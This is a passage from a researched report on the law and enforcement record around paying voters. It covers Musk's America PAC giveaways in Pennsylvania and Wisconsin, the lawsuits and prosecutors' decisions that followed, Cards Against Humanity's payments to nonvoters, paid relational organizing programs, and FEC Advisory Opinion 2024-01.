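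The law firm Davis+Gilbert, which advises advertisers, noted in *Elon Musk, a Sweepstakes and Law Enforcement* (Davis+Gilbert, 2024) that the PAC could have avoided the legal problem simply by requiring entrants to have registered before it announced the sweepstakes. The firm contrasted the PAC's sweepstakes with those run by two get-out-the-vote groups, HeadCount and Michelle Obama's When We All Vote, which did not require entrants to be registered. Senator Tom Cotton had cited the two groups as evidence that the government was singling out Republicans.

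Cotton was responding to press reports, published by October 23, that the Justice Department had sent America PAC a letter warning that the giveaway might violate the federal ban. The department did not release the letter, so its reasoning can only be inferred, though Davis+Gilbert thought it probably rested on the registration theory. The PAC announced no winner on October 23, but it announced two the next day and continued the giveaway until the election.

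Hans von Spakovsky, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended the legality of the payments in *No, Elon Musk Is NOT Breaking Federal Election Law* (von Spakovsky, 2024). In his view, the PAC was paying already registered voters to sign a petition. He argued that campaigns also pay focus group members, and normally admit only registered voters, yet nobody considers this paying for registration. He accepted that some people might register in order to sign, but argued that the statute prohibits only a direct exchange of money for registration.

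The comparison to focus groups is partly right, because limiting participation to registered voters does not automatically amount to paying people to register. But focus-group recruiters look for people who are already registered, and hardly anyone registers in the hope of being recruited. Musk advertised his offer to tens of millions of people while some of them could still register. A registration cutoff date would have excluded only people who registered after hearing about the money, and the PAC would still have had its existing voters, their data and the publicity.

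That omission seems to me the best evidence for Hasen's reading, though haste would explain it as well as design would.

Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The warning letter would help them, because a group that carries on after a written warning can hardly claim not to know the law. The PAC could respond that its lawyers had approved the terms. Von Spakovsky thought the lawyers had drafted the petition specifically to stay within the law.

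No court has decided the question. The Justice Department has announced no charges. Trump, whose campaign the petition served, took office in January 2025 and gave Musk a government post. The usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions expires in the fall of 2029.

### Krasner's lottery case

Krasner, a Democrat, sued in state court on October 28, eight days before the election. He expressly left vote buying out of the case and claimed that Musk and the PAC were running an illegal lottery and deceiving consumers. The lottery claim had a practical advantage because Pennsylvania treats any lottery the state has not authorized as a public nuisance, and a prosecutor can ask a judge to stop one without showing why the organizers held it or whether anyone registered because of it.

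Under Pennsylvania law, a lottery has three elements: a prize, a winner determined by chance, and consideration, meaning something the player gives up to enter. The prize was the million dollars, and Musk had said it would be awarded "randomly." Krasner argued that signers gave consideration by providing their personal data and a political pledge.

Musk's lawyers tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that a state judge should not handle a dispute about a presidential election (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). A federal judge sent it back to state court on November 1, less than six hours after the lawyers had explained their argument in writing, according to *Phila. DA’s Office Statement on Federal Judge Remanding Suit Against America PAC* (2024). The state court hearing took place on November 4, with one day of the giveaway left.

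In court, Musk's lawyer Chris Gober abandoned the claim of random selection, saying that the recipients "are not chosen by chance" and that the PAC already knew who the last two would be. The PAC's director, Chris Young, testified that staff vetted people in advance to "feel out their personality" and check that their values matched the group's. Recipients signed nondisclosure agreements and knew they would go on stage, but not that they would get the money. Krasner's lawyer confronted Young with a post in which Musk had promised signers "a daily chance of winning $1M!" Young conceded that "randomly" was not the word he would have chosen. The exchange appears in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk’s $1 million-a-day voter sweepstakes can proceed, a Pennsylvania judge says* (2024).

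A lottery requires chance, and Judge Angelo Foglietta refused to stop the giveaway that day. In a written opinion on November 12, he held that the elements of a lottery were missing, according to Inside Global Tech's *Pennsylvania Court Finds Promotion Program During Presidential Campaign Not a Lottery* (2024). He found that the PAC had made clear it was choosing paid spokespeople, NBC Philadelphia (2024) reported. Krasner also claimed that the PAC had scammed people out of their information, but Foglietta saw no evidence of misuse "beyond mere speculation" (quoted in Dale, *Prosecutor failed to show that Musk's $1M-a-day sweepstakes was an illegal lottery*, 2024). Four weeks after the petition opened, though, an outsider could hardly have had such evidence. Because Krasner had not alleged vote buying, the ruling did not settle whether the registered-voter condition was legal.

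### How the defense led to fraud claims

Krasner had anticipated this defense, arguing in his complaint that if the winners weren't random, Musk and the PAC would be admitting that they had deceived people. On November 5, the day after the hearing, two signers sued over the alleged deception, Jacqueline McAferty of Arizona in federal court in Austin, Texas, and Robert Alvarez in Michigan. Benny-Morrison (2024) reported in *Voters sue Musk for fraud over $1 million election sweepstakes* that McAferty said she would never have signed or handed over her information had she known she had no chance of winning. Joy Harvick, also from Arizona, filed a similar suit in Austin six days later.

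A fraud plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and that relying on it caused the plaintiff a loss. Gober's account of how the PAC picked recipients was strong evidence that the PAC had made a false statement. The loss was harder to show because signing the petition was free.

In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the Michigan case because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury and so lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court (Eslinger, *Musk Beats Attorney's $1M PAC Giveaway Fraud Suit*, 2025). Two months later in Austin, Judge Robert Pitman let McAferty's suit go ahead on the theory of lost benefit of the bargain (Mealey's, *Federal Judge*, 2025). On this theory, a person who trades her information for a chance at $1 million and gets no chance has lost the value of what the other side promised.

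That value was small for any one person. With a million entrants, a fair daily draw for $1 million is worth about a dollar a day to each, so someone who signed on October 19 lost roughly $18, or somewhat more if the pool was smaller at first. The total across all signers comes to about $18 million. Few people would sue over $18, so McAferty and Harvick both sought to represent everyone who had signed.

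The defendants also argued that "red flags" should have warned signers. Pitman still thought it plausible that a signer would have relied on Musk's word "randomly," according to The Independent. His view is in tension with Foglietta's finding that the PAC had been clear about choosing spokespeople, but Foglietta was weighing the evidence for an emergency order, while Pitman was asking only whether McAferty's allegations, if true, would amount to fraud. In September 2025 Pitman let Harvick's fraud claim proceed too.

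The lawsuits then focused on what Musk had known. Young testified in February 2026 that he was "surprised" by Musk's choice of words, which did not match the program he had discussed with the PAC's lawyers. In June, Magistrate Judge Susan Hightower called it an open question whether Musk had spoken recklessly, Reuters (2026) reported. She ordered him to testify under oath in both cases and recommended that McAferty's fraud claim continue but her breach of contract claim end.

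Pitman accepted both recommendations on August 18, 2026. According to CleanTechnica's *Famous US Automaker Faces The Music As Million-Dollar Vote Scheme Goes South*, the ruling opened a 60-day window for deciding whether the suit could proceed as a class action. Certification would have exposed Musk and the PAC to claims from more than a million people at once.

On October 15, two days before the 60 days were up, the parties told the court that they had settled both Texas cases. *Elon Musk agrees to settle lawsuits over 2024 election lottery* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that they disclosed no terms and that the settlements needed the court's approval. Musk and the PAC denied the allegations throughout. *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that the parties asked for a 30-day pause to finish the agreement, that Pitman had never certified a class, and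 that the settlement spares Musk the deposition. A jury trial had been scheduled for November 2027.

Harvick and McAferty had also asked the court to order the PAC to destroy the information it had collected. It is not public whether the settlements address this request. No court ordered the PAC to delete any records in the two years between the first suit and the 2026 midterms.

### The unpaid referral money

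Other signers sued over the smaller payments. In April 2025 a Pennsylvania canvasser, filing as John Doe, sued America PAC for breach of contract and under the state's wage law, on behalf of everyone in Pennsylvania whom the PAC had not paid in full. He alleged that it had paid his hourly wage and some of his referral money but still owed him at least $20,000, the equivalent of 200 referrals at $100 each. The next month three more voters, including Anthony Maglietta of Lancaster, filed a second suit on behalf of signers across the country.

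America PAC replied that it had paid canvassers tens of millions of dollars and was committed to paying for every legitimate signature. WHYY's *Lawsuit claims Musk failed to make promised payments over 2024 petition signatures* reported that the PAC also claimed the right to withhold money from "fraudsters." On its website, the PAC said mismatched information was holding up some checks. Some of this is plausible, because a bounty of $100 a name gives people a reason to invent names, and any group paying one has to check for that. But the PAC alone decides which signatures pass, and it already has a signer's data by the time he learns that his signature has failed.

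In January 2026 Judge Wendy Beetlestone let most of both cases proceed. Musk remained a defendant despite arguing that he was not personally a party to any contract with the signers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Potentially Liable in Presidential Election Bounty Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs then struggled to get documents. Their lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan, told the judge that the PAC had referred her to its vendors, which had referred her back to the PAC. Karbal (2026) reported in *Lawyer says Elon Musk's PAC won't turnover docs in lawsuit* that both sides asked in July to move the class certification deadline to November 30, which would be the third extension. Dozens of people had contacted Liss-Riordan, and she described most of them as Musk followers.

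These suits treat the offer as an ordinary promise, but Hasen thinks it was a crime. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal bargains, and the federal ban also covers the person paid. If Hasen is right, anyone who registered to vote in order to collect the $100 has a weak claim to it and some reason not to pursue it. The PAC could use that argument against them only by suggesting that it had committed a felony itself.

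## Elon Musk's 2025 offer to Wisconsin voters and the 17 months that followed

On March 20, 2025, America PAC opened another paid petition, only for Wisconsin. The state was to elect a justice to its Supreme Court on April 1, and the result would decide whether liberals kept their 4-3 majority. Musk backed the conservative, Brad Schimel, against the liberal, Susan Crawford. The "Petition in Opposition to Activist Judges" condemned judges who impose their own views. Until election day, registered Wisconsin voters could collect $100 for signing it and another $100 for each registered voter they referred.

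About a week later the PAC gave $1 million to a Green Bay man who had signed. *Wisconsin AG asks state's top court to stop Musk's $1 million payments* (Bauer, 2025) reports that he had donated to Schimel and to the state Republican Party. Until then the scheme had followed the 2024 pattern and had not made voting a condition. But at 11:57 p.m. on Thursday, March 27, Musk wrote on X that he would give a talk in Wisconsin that Sunday, open only to people who had already voted in the Supreme Court election, and would also hand over two $1 million checks "in appreciation for you taking the time to vote." Because the talk was two days before the election, only early voters could qualify.

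The post was gone by 12:20 the next afternoon, and Musk had put up a replacement by 12:28, according to the attorney general's complaint (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *Summons*, 2025). Entry was now open to people who had signed the petition, and the two checks would go to "spokesmen" for it. America PAC had described its 2024 winners the same way when it defended itself in Philadelphia.

On Sunday Musk gave the checks to two people at a rally in Green Bay, one of them the president of the Wisconsin College Republicans, bringing the total to three. On Tuesday Schimel lost by 10 points. The race cost more than $115 million, about $25 million of it from Musk and his PACs (van Wagtendonk, 2026, *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk*). As with the Los Angeles lottery, the result alone can't show what effect the payments had.

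### What the Wisconsin statute covers

The federal ban did not apply because no federal contest was on the ballot. The state law that applied, the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Election bribery*, covers anyone who "offers, gives, lends or promises" something of value "in order to induce any elector to" vote, go to the polls, or vote for or against a particular person. As under federal law, an offer alone breaks the law, a voter who accepts is also liable, and it doesn't matter which candidate the voter chooses.

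The Wisconsin law is broader in some ways. It covers payments for staying home, as section 597 does federally, and money given "on account of" a person's having voted, so a payer can't avoid the law by rewarding only people who have already voted. It also covers paying one person to get another to vote. The federal ban lets a campaign pay Ann for persuading Bob to register, but Wisconsin's law, read literally, would forbid paying her to get him to the polls. That reading would also forbid paying any canvasser on election day, so a court would probably read the law more narrowly.

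The Wisconsin law does not mention registration, so the registration argument against the 2024 payments fails here. A challenge to the $100 payments has to show that the PAC made them to get people to vote. Musk's Thursday night post is much easier to challenge because he named voting as the condition.

The size of the payment is irrelevant. In *State v. Huff* (2009), a state appeals court upheld the conviction of a defendant who had driven undercover officers to a polling station and paid them $5 when they came out with "I Voted" stickers. Attorney General Josh Kaul, a Democrat, relied on that case in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Emergency Petition for Original Action* (2025).

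### Three courts in three days

Wisconsin lets its attorney general sue to stop an election violation before it happens, and Kaul did so on Friday afternoon, within 16 hours of Musk's post and two days before the rally. The Dane County clerk's office, which assigns cases at random among 17 judges, gave this one to Susan Crawford, a candidate in the election. She stepped aside, and so did all her colleagues, who had endorsed or supported her in some way.

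The case went to Judge W. Andrew Voigt in Columbia County, who first heard of it at 3:52 p.m. and had decided it without a hearing by 4:50. Voigt (2025), in *Dismissal Order*, explained that a plaintiff must establish four things to get a temporary restraining order, and that Kaul's complaint ignored two of them. It did not allege irreparable harm or address whether the state had another adequate remedy. Kaul's lawyers had sent more documents electronically, but the clerk's staff went home before these came through, so Voigt never saw them.

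On Saturday the Wisconsin Court of Appeals also turned Kaul down. It wrote in *State of Wisconsin ex rel. Josh Kaul v. Elon Musk* (2025) that it may only supervise lower courts in such a case and is "not permitted to be the first court to decide" whether Musk was breaking the law.

On Sunday, hours before the rally, Kaul went to the state Supreme Court. The file was now fuller, with Musk's response, further replies from both sides and an outside brief supporting Kaul. The justices still refused to take the case, and their order, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kaul v. Musk* (2025), gives no reasons. The four liberal justices added only a note on why they had not stepped aside, although some members of the court had supported a candidate. If they had stepped aside, too few justices would have remained to hear the case. Kaul's paperwork therefore explains only his first defeat, and partisan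 sympathy does not explain this one.

Voigt formally dismissed the original suit on election day, at Kaul's request. He wrote that he had "never reached any conclusion" about whether Musk's actions were illegal, and he accused Kaul of abusing the justice system by filing just before the courthouse closed for the weekend. The accusation has some merit. The $100 offer had been public for eight days, and *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (Becker et al., 2025), filed with the Supreme Court, reports that a group of former officials and others had written to Kaul earlier that week to urge an investigation, so his office could have had a draft ready. But until late on Thursday the PAC had asked only for signatures and referrals, and a suit over those would have been much harder to win.

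### The commission and the prosecutor

Voters from Milwaukee and Green Bay also complained to the Wisconsin Elections Commission, which has three Democratic and three Republican members. On July 9, 2026, the commissioners voted 5-1 in closed session to refer the complaints to the district attorney in Brown County, where Green Bay is, so at least two Republicans supported the referral. According to *Elon Musk's $1 million offers to voters in Wisconsin election* (Bauer, 2026), the motion found probable cause that Musk had broken the law by offering $1 million on social media to people who voted, "in order to induce them to vote in that election." As reported, the finding covered only the post, not the $100 payments.

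Because of a conflict of interest, the case passed to a special prosecutor, La Crosse County District Attorney Tim Gruenke. He is a Democrat (ABC News, *Elon Musk won't face election bribery charges in Wisconsin, state prosecutor says*, 2026). On August 25 he declined to bring charges. Charniak (2026) published his statement in *Wisconsin declines to charge Elon Musk over bribery complaint*.

Gruenke thought the first post could be read in two ways. In the first reading, Musk was offering voters a chance in a lottery. In the second, he was offering them a free ticket to a talk, which Gruenke did not consider a thing of value, and offering a fee to two spokesmen he had already picked. Either way, Gruenke wrote, Musk had corrected the post within about twelve hours, and "nobody was paid anything of value for voting or promising to vote." He said he had routinely helped campaigns of both parties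 fix such problems, and that without the famous name and the large sums this was just "a poorly worded statement." He did not believe a jury would convict.

The commissioners needed only probable cause, a fairly low bar, while a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Gruenke doubted that jurors would convict even if he persuaded them that the original post was a bribe. Still, parts of his reasoning are weak. The reading that favors Musk depends on the idea of spokesmen, which Musk introduced only in the replacement post. In the original, he had described the money as thanks for voting. And the statute forbids offers, so it is no legal defense that nobody collected, though jurors might well care about it.

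Gruenke's view of the ticket is easier to defend. Hasen had thought that free admission to Musk's talks in Pennsylvania was probably illegal under federal law. But Wisconsin defines "anything of value" in terms of money and objects worth more than $1, and a seat at a talk is arguably neither.

### Does withdrawing an offer cure it?

Kaul's lawyers told the Supreme Court that Musk "cannot unring the bell," and they have the better argument on the wording of the statute, because the offense is complete once someone makes the offer. A voter could have read the post on Thursday night, voted early on Friday morning in the hope of a seat, and learned at lunchtime that the terms had changed, when she could no longer take back her ballot.

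The correction also had a much smaller audience. The Wisconsin Democracy Campaign, a campaign finance watchdog, later sued Musk, and its *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Motions to Dismiss* (2026) lists 19.9 million views for the first post and 2.5 million for the second. Many of those views came from outside the state, and news outlets covered the change, so the gap among Wisconsin voters was probably smaller than eight to one.

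How much Musk withdrew is also disputed. The rally, the date and the two checks stayed the same. The Wisconsin Democracy Campaign alleges that people who wanted to attend had to fill in an online form asking how they had voted or planned to vote, with no option for people who did not plan to vote. If that is right, the PAC had moved the voting condition from Musk's post to the registration page. Gruenke's published statement does not mention the form, and no court has tested the allegation. In a video the PAC posted after the rally, one of the winners said she had done exactly what Musk told everyone to do, which was to sign, refer friends and family, and vote, "and now I have a million dollars."

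A campaign that will face the same charge whether or not it corrects an illegal offer has less reason to correct it, which is a practical argument for leniency. But a campaign could exploit that leniency by running an illegal offer overnight, collecting the publicity and changing the terms the next day. Prosecutors could avoid both problems by seeking a lighter penalty when a campaign promptly corrects its offer, while still treating the original offer as an offense.

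Carl Brown's case in Kentucky doesn't settle the question. He too had taken back his promise, but he won because the Constitution protected the promise itself.

Musk claimed the same protection. His lawyers argued that the giveaways were free speech, intended to build a grassroots movement against activist judges and "not to expressly advocate for or against any candidate." That argument is weak because the statute forbids paying people to vote, whether or not the payment favors a candidate. The PAC's own videos also undercut it, since they showed the rally's winners next to signs reading "Vote Schimel on April 1." And unlike Brown, Musk promised private checks to two people. The defense is stronger for the $100 payments, because signing a petition is political speech and the statute does not prohibit paying for it. No court has ruled on either claim.

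### The civil suit

In June 2025, the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign and two voters sued Musk, America PAC and United States of America Inc., a Musk-funded group that sent out the $100 payments. The plaintiffs asked a judge to declare the scheme an illegal bribe and an illegal lottery, and to bar Musk from making similar payments to voters again, according to CBS News' *Wisconsin lawsuit seeks to ban Elon Musk from ever offering $1 million*.

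Musk's lawyers had the case moved from Dane County to Brown County and asked the court to dismiss it. Among other things, they argued that only the Elections Commission could enforce the election laws in a civil case and that the dispute was moot. The plaintiffs replied that a payment scheme takes days to run and a lawsuit takes far longer, so a court that refuses to rule after the scheme ends will never rule. American courts often make an exception to mootness for disputes of this kind.

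Judge Marc Hammer dismissed the suit on November 19, 2026, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. He found that the harm they described, to Wisconsin's democracy, was "not a concrete enough injury." The two voters said they had spent extra time campaigning against the scheme, and one said she had given thousands of dollars to campaigns, significantly more than she had planned, but Hammer considered this a normal part of election season. He did not decide whether the payments broke state law, according to International Business Times UK's *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Elon Musk Bribery Suit* (2026).

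In the Texas fraud cases over the 2024 giveaway, the people with standing had signed the petition. But people who signed for money have little reason to call the offer a bribe, especially in Wisconsin, where taking a bribe for a vote is also an offense. Citizens who object to the bribery itself have to rely on public officials to bring the case.

### 516 days from offer to decision

Enforcement lag is the time between an offer and a decision by an authority able to stop or punish it. In Wisconsin, the authorities that acted before the money changed hands did not consider whether the offer was legal, and those that did consider it acted more than a year later.

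| Date | Event | Days after the post | View on whether the offer was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | Musk offers $1 million checks to people who have voted | 0 | |
| March 28 | Musk changes the terms; Kaul sues; Voigt refuses an order | 1 | None |
| March 29 | Court of Appeals refuses | 2 | None |
| March 30 | Supreme Court refuses; Musk hands over two checks | 3 | None |
| April 1 | Schimel loses the election | 5 | |
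| July 9, 2026 | Elections Commission refers the case | 469 | Probable cause of bribery |
| August 25 | Gruenke declines to charge | 516 | A jury would not convict |
| November 19 | Hammer dismisses the civil suit | 602 | None |

Gruenke announced his decision less than seven weeks after the commission's vote, so nearly all of the delay came before the referral. Because state law keeps the complaints confidential, it is unclear when the commission received them or why it took so long.

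By the time the commissioners voted, Crawford had been on the court for almost a year, and Wisconsin had held another Supreme Court election, which the liberal Chris Taylor won. If Schimel had won narrowly in 2025, he would already have been deciding cases when the commissioners found that his main backer had probably bribed voters.

Wisconsin will elect a justice every spring through 2030, and no court has yet ruled on whether a campaign may pay voters in those races. A campaign's lawyers could reasonably conclude from Gruenke's statement that an offer to pay for votes will bring no charges if the campaign rewrites it within half a day.

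## Payments for voting plans, classes and contact lists: two American programs

America PAC paid every eligible signer in a state the same amount. In October 2024, days after the PAC's petition opened, the company behind the party game Cards Against Humanity announced that it would pay only Americans who had not voted in 2020, in amounts that varied up to $100. To collect, they had to write an apology for staying home, make a plan to vote and post "Donald Trump is a human toilet" on social media. They did not have to prove that they then voted, according to CBS News' *Cards Against Humanity offers to pay nonvoters to go to the polls*.

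The company said on its website that it was "exploiting a legal loophole," and ended its social media promotion with the line "This whole thing should probably be illegal!" NBC DFW's *Cards Against Humanity offers payouts to new swing-state voters* reported that the company also urged people in the seven swing states to sign Musk's petition and name Cards Against Humanity as their referrer, so that America PAC would owe it $47 for each of them.

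### A price for each voter

Applicants entered their personal details on the website, and the company looked them up in voter records it had bought from a broker. The company boasted on the site about how easy this had been. People who had voted in 2020 were not paid. Among the rest, Democratic-leaning people in the seven swing states could earn the most. Since ballots are secret, the lean must have been an estimate, of the kind brokers make from party registration, age and neighborhood.

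In effect, the company used a voter file to set a price for each person. Campaigns have a reason to do this because the votes they gain from an offer depend on who receives it. Suppose an offer raises turnout in some group by *g* percentage points, and a share *s* of the additional voters support the payer's side. The payer's side gains *g* × *s* votes per hundred people and the other side gains *g* × (1 − *s*), so the payer's net gain is *g* × (2*s* − 1). If the additional voters are evenly split, the net gain is zero however much turnout rises. If 80 percent support the payer's side, the net gain is 60 percent of the additional votes. People who always vote have a *g* near zero, so paying them is a waste, and an additional vote in a safe state is unlikely to affect a presidential race.

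Cards Against Humanity avoided much of the waste in Panagopoulos's flat $25 offer by excluding everyone who had voted in the last presidential election. The insult to Trump also helped by screening out people whose politics the broker had guessed wrong, since few Trump supporters would post it under their own names for $100.

Lawyers disagreed about the offer. Hasen said it came "very close" to being illegal, but pointed to fine print saying people did not have to vote to get the money. Votebeat reported that Jessica Levinson of Loyola Law School called the distinction "flimsy" because paying someone to make a plan to vote sounds like paying them to vote.

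Hasen's argument is strong on the wording of the federal ban, which concerns payment "for voting," because a person could take the $100 and stay home without breaking any promise. Levinson is more persuasive on the company's purpose. The company noted that Trump had lost Georgia in 2020 by only 12,000 votes, fewer than the number of nonvoters it planned to reach, and it is hard to see why it would make that comparison unless it aimed to produce votes. CBS News described the money as payment "to cast a ballot," so some readers probably thought they had to vote to earn it. The offer looks even harder to defend in Wisconsin, one of the seven states where the company paid most, because the state's bribery law depends on what the payer meant to induce.

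The website soon listed 1,767 participants, but by later that month the company appeared to have ended the effort, according to Votebeat, whose questions it did not answer. ProPublica's *Cards Against Humanity Pac POST-GENERAL Filings* shows that the company's super PAC spent $434,962 in the reporting period that ended on November 25 and had $7,426 left. It is unclear how much of the spending went to voters, but at $100 each, the whole sum would have paid fewer than 4,400 people.

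### Hiring people to talk to their friends

In an ordinary paid canvass, a campaign hires people to knock on strangers' doors with a list of addresses and a script. This is lawful because the money is for work. In paid relational organizing, the campaign instead pays people to contact their own friends and relatives about an election, usually through an app that logs the contacts.

Jon Ossoff's Senate campaign in Georgia was the first big test of the method. With nearly unlimited cash and two months to spend it before the January 2021 runoff, the campaign hired 2,800 Georgians to talk to people they knew. It deliberately looked for workers with little or no voting history, according to Hot Air's *The new Dem organizing strategy catching fire ahead of the midterms* (2022).

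Recruiting often starts with a text message. Two days before the 2024 election, a progressive group called Turnout the Vote sent one inviting the recipient to become a "Voting Ambassador," work remotely and earn up to $200 for making sure people knew how important it was to vote for Kamala Harris. Swann (2024) examined the message for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No, this advocacy group isn’t paying people $200 to vote*.

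The recruit then connects her contacts to the campaign's data. Turnout PAC, a Democratic group that began using the method in 2021, says its app links each "Community Mobilizer" to people in her network whom the group has identified as inconsistent Democratic voters. She talks to them, and her pay is based on the log of those conversations. After the election, the campaign can check the voter file to see which of her friends voted.

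The Democratic firm Relentless has run some of the largest programs. For Georgia's 2022 Senate runoff, it paid 1,455 people $200 each, and they contacted more than 58,000 potential voters, according to Axios' *New campaign tool* (2022). That is about $5 a contact. In 2024 it set out to recruit 35,000 people and pay them up to $400 each for speaking with at least 60 others, or 2.1 million people, according to Cardinal & Pine (2024). Full pay for the workers alone would have cost $14 million, or just under $7 a contact. Like Ossoff, the firm wanted to recruit low-turnout voters as workers.

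Offers like these can confuse the people who get them. The recipient of the Turnout the Vote message asked whether it was legal to pay her "to vote a certain way," and the group replied that compensation was never tied to votes. A screenshot on Instagram led to a claim that the group was paying $200 for votes for Harris, which Swann rated false. The group's spokesperson, Greta Carnes, said that ambassadors did not need to be registered or to vote, and that the group did not pay them for getting anyone else to register or vote. Michael Morley, an election-law professor at Florida State University, told PolitiFact that the ban on paying for votes protects people's freedom to decide for themselves, which is a different concern from "hiring people to drive voter turnout."

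### Whether friends raise turnout

The best-known figures come from people who promised to vote. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Building Relationships Building Power* reports that in Ward 5 of Cleveland in November 2022, turnout was 15 percent overall but 42 percent among residents who had promised neighborhood captains they would vote. In Cleveland Heights the figures were 49 and 65 percent. But people willing to promise are more likely to vote anyway, so the gaps overstate what the captains achieved, perhaps by a lot.

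Before the 2018 midterms, a mobile app called Outvote, which helped people text their friends about voting, randomized part of the process that determined which contacts users messaged. This made it easier to isolate the effect of a message. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout in the 2018 US Midterm Elections* (Schein, Vafa, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a message raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among people who received one because of the random assignment. This is a very large effect for a text message, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so the true effect could be modest.

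The experiment also had a problem common to most efforts of this kind: many people never send the messages. *Turnout Nation*, an evaluation of a program that made each volunteer responsible for a small group of acquaintances, attributes the low follow-through in earlier campaigns to loose coordination and supervision. It likens the remedy to the block captains of the old political machines, each of whom had a list of voters to bring out. Paying people is another remedy, but a worker who earns $7 for each logged conversation has a reason to log conversations that never took place.

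Under Relentless's 2024 terms, a worker paid $400 for 60 conversations would bring out about five additional voters, at roughly $80 each, if each conversation raised a friend's chance of voting by 8.3 percentage points. At the low end of the interval around that estimate, she would bring out fewer than one, at over $550 per additional voter. Both figures assume that a paid conversation works as well as a volunteer's text, that every conversation happened and that no friend heard from two workers. Door-to-door canvassing looks cheaper, at J-PAL's estimate of about $20 per additional voter, though canvassers may struggle to find people whom a relative can reach by phone.

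### The $25 class in Texas

Texas Majority PAC, a state-registered Democratic committee, adopted the method for the 2026 elections. In a July campaign finance report, it listed $500,000 to Relentless for a "paid relational program," which recruits people who seldom vote and pays them for the time they spend persuading and mobilizing friends and family.

On September 16, 2026, the conservative outlet Townhall published an undercover video of Sky McAdams, an organizing manager at the PAC. "We are paying people $25 to attend a one-hour Zoom class," he said. He said the class taught why voting was important and why Republicans were causing "all of these bad things," and he called it "a roundabout way of paying people for their votes, essentially." *Texas Dem group allegedly ‘paying’ for votes, operative claims in undercover video*, a New York Post story (Christenson, 2026), reported that he also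 called the practice a bit of a "gray" area. Texas was electing a U.S. senator that fall, so the federal ban applied.

The PAC fired him by the next day. A spokesperson told the news site Texas Scorecard that "participants in the program are being paid for grassroots organizing work" and that "one rogue employee" had described it wrongly (Curtis 2026, *Texas Majority PAC Fires Operative*).

The PAC's explanation is plausible. Employers pay for training, and someone about to spend weeks talking to friends about an election might well need an hour of it. But McAdams described a lesson for voters that did not cover how to do a job. The PAC had also faced a similar accusation from a fellow Democrat. In May, while State Representative Vikki Goodwin was in a primary runoff for lieutenant governor, documents began to circulate about a "civic education" program the PAC backed. The program had paid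 people $100 to attend classes promoting her opponent and had tested the classes' "persuasive impact" on voters, according to her campaign's *Rep. Vikki Goodwin Calls out TMP Primary Election Interference*. Goodwin had an incentive to portray the program as unfavorably as possible, but if her account is right, the PAC paid people that spring simply to listen.

*Rep. Fallon Calls for DOJ Investigation Into Texas Majority PAC* (Curtis, 2026) reported on September 18 that Pat Fallon, a Republican congressman from Texas, had asked the Justice Department to investigate the group. Twelve days later, in *Thanks to Townhall's Undercover Video, DOJ Announces Investigation Into Texas Majority PAC* (Curtis, 2026), Townhall credited its own video with prompting an investigation. Townhall is the only source for the claim that the department opened one, and no charges have become public.

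### Advisory Opinion 2024-01

Election lawyers already knew Texas Majority PAC because in January 2024 it had asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether the cost of a canvassing program would count as a contribution to federal candidates if it consulted them about the program. The PAC wanted to hire vendors to knock on the doors of voters it had selected and read them a script that could urge them to vote for those candidates. Texas law lets the PAC raise unlimited sums from individuals, but federal law caps what a PAC may give a candidate, currently at $3,500 or $5,000 per election depending on the type of PAC. Federal law also treats money that a group spends in coordination with a candidate as a contribution to that candidate.

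In *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), four of the FEC's six commissioners concluded that neither of two rules on coordinated spending applied to the canvassing, so the PAC could spend as much as it liked. The first rule covers only "public communications" such as broadcasts, mass mailings, phone banks and other general political advertising. The commission reasoned that advertisers typically pay for access to an audience that somebody else has built, as when they buy time on a television station. Here the PAC would choose the audience itself, and its canvassers would have no existing relationship with the voters. They would also speak to people face to face, which the commission considered fundamentally different from mass media. The second rule covers other coordinated spending, but the commission reads it as excluding money spent on communications, and a canvasser's script is a communication.

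The commission did set one limit. If the PAC gave a candidate the canvass data for less than its market value, that would be a contribution.

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign finance rules, sued in May 2026 to overturn the opinion. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the reasoning circular because the commission treated a canvass as a communication under one rule but not under the other. Two commissioners had voted for a draft that compared canvassing to phone banks and mass mailings and would have counted the cost as a contribution. The complaint also says that none of the groups that publicly announced plans to coordinate canvassing with candidates or parties reported any coordinated spending. The Republican National Committee asked to join the case in July. As of August, the FEC's page on the case listed no ruling on the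 merits.

It is doubtful whether the opinion covers paid relational organizing. Only people whose activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the PAC's proposal may rely on it, and the commission stressed that canvassers would be strangers to the voters. In a relational program, the PAC pays workers to contact people they know. Ann built the audience in her address book, and paying her to use it looks rather like the commission's description of advertising. The organizers can still use the face-to-face argument when Ann talks to people in person, but it is weaker when she texts them. These questions matter only if a PAC consults a federal candidate about its program, and nobody has shown that Texas Majority PAC consulted one about the 2026 classes.

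The opinion is also no defense to a charge of vote buying. It settles how campaign finance law treats the spending, and nobody asked the FEC whether the person receiving the money was really a worker.

### When a paid recruiter is a paid voter

The organizers' standard answer is that they would pay a recruit who stayed home on Election Day. This answer is good but incomplete, and Cards Against Humanity gave it too. The two programs differ in whether the payer gets anything for the money besides the person's own vote. Somebody who talks to 60 friends does work that a campaign would otherwise pay a canvasser to do. An apology and a voting plan are of no use to anyone unless the writer votes. The post about Trump was arguably worth something as advertising, though hardly $100 when most people have few followers.

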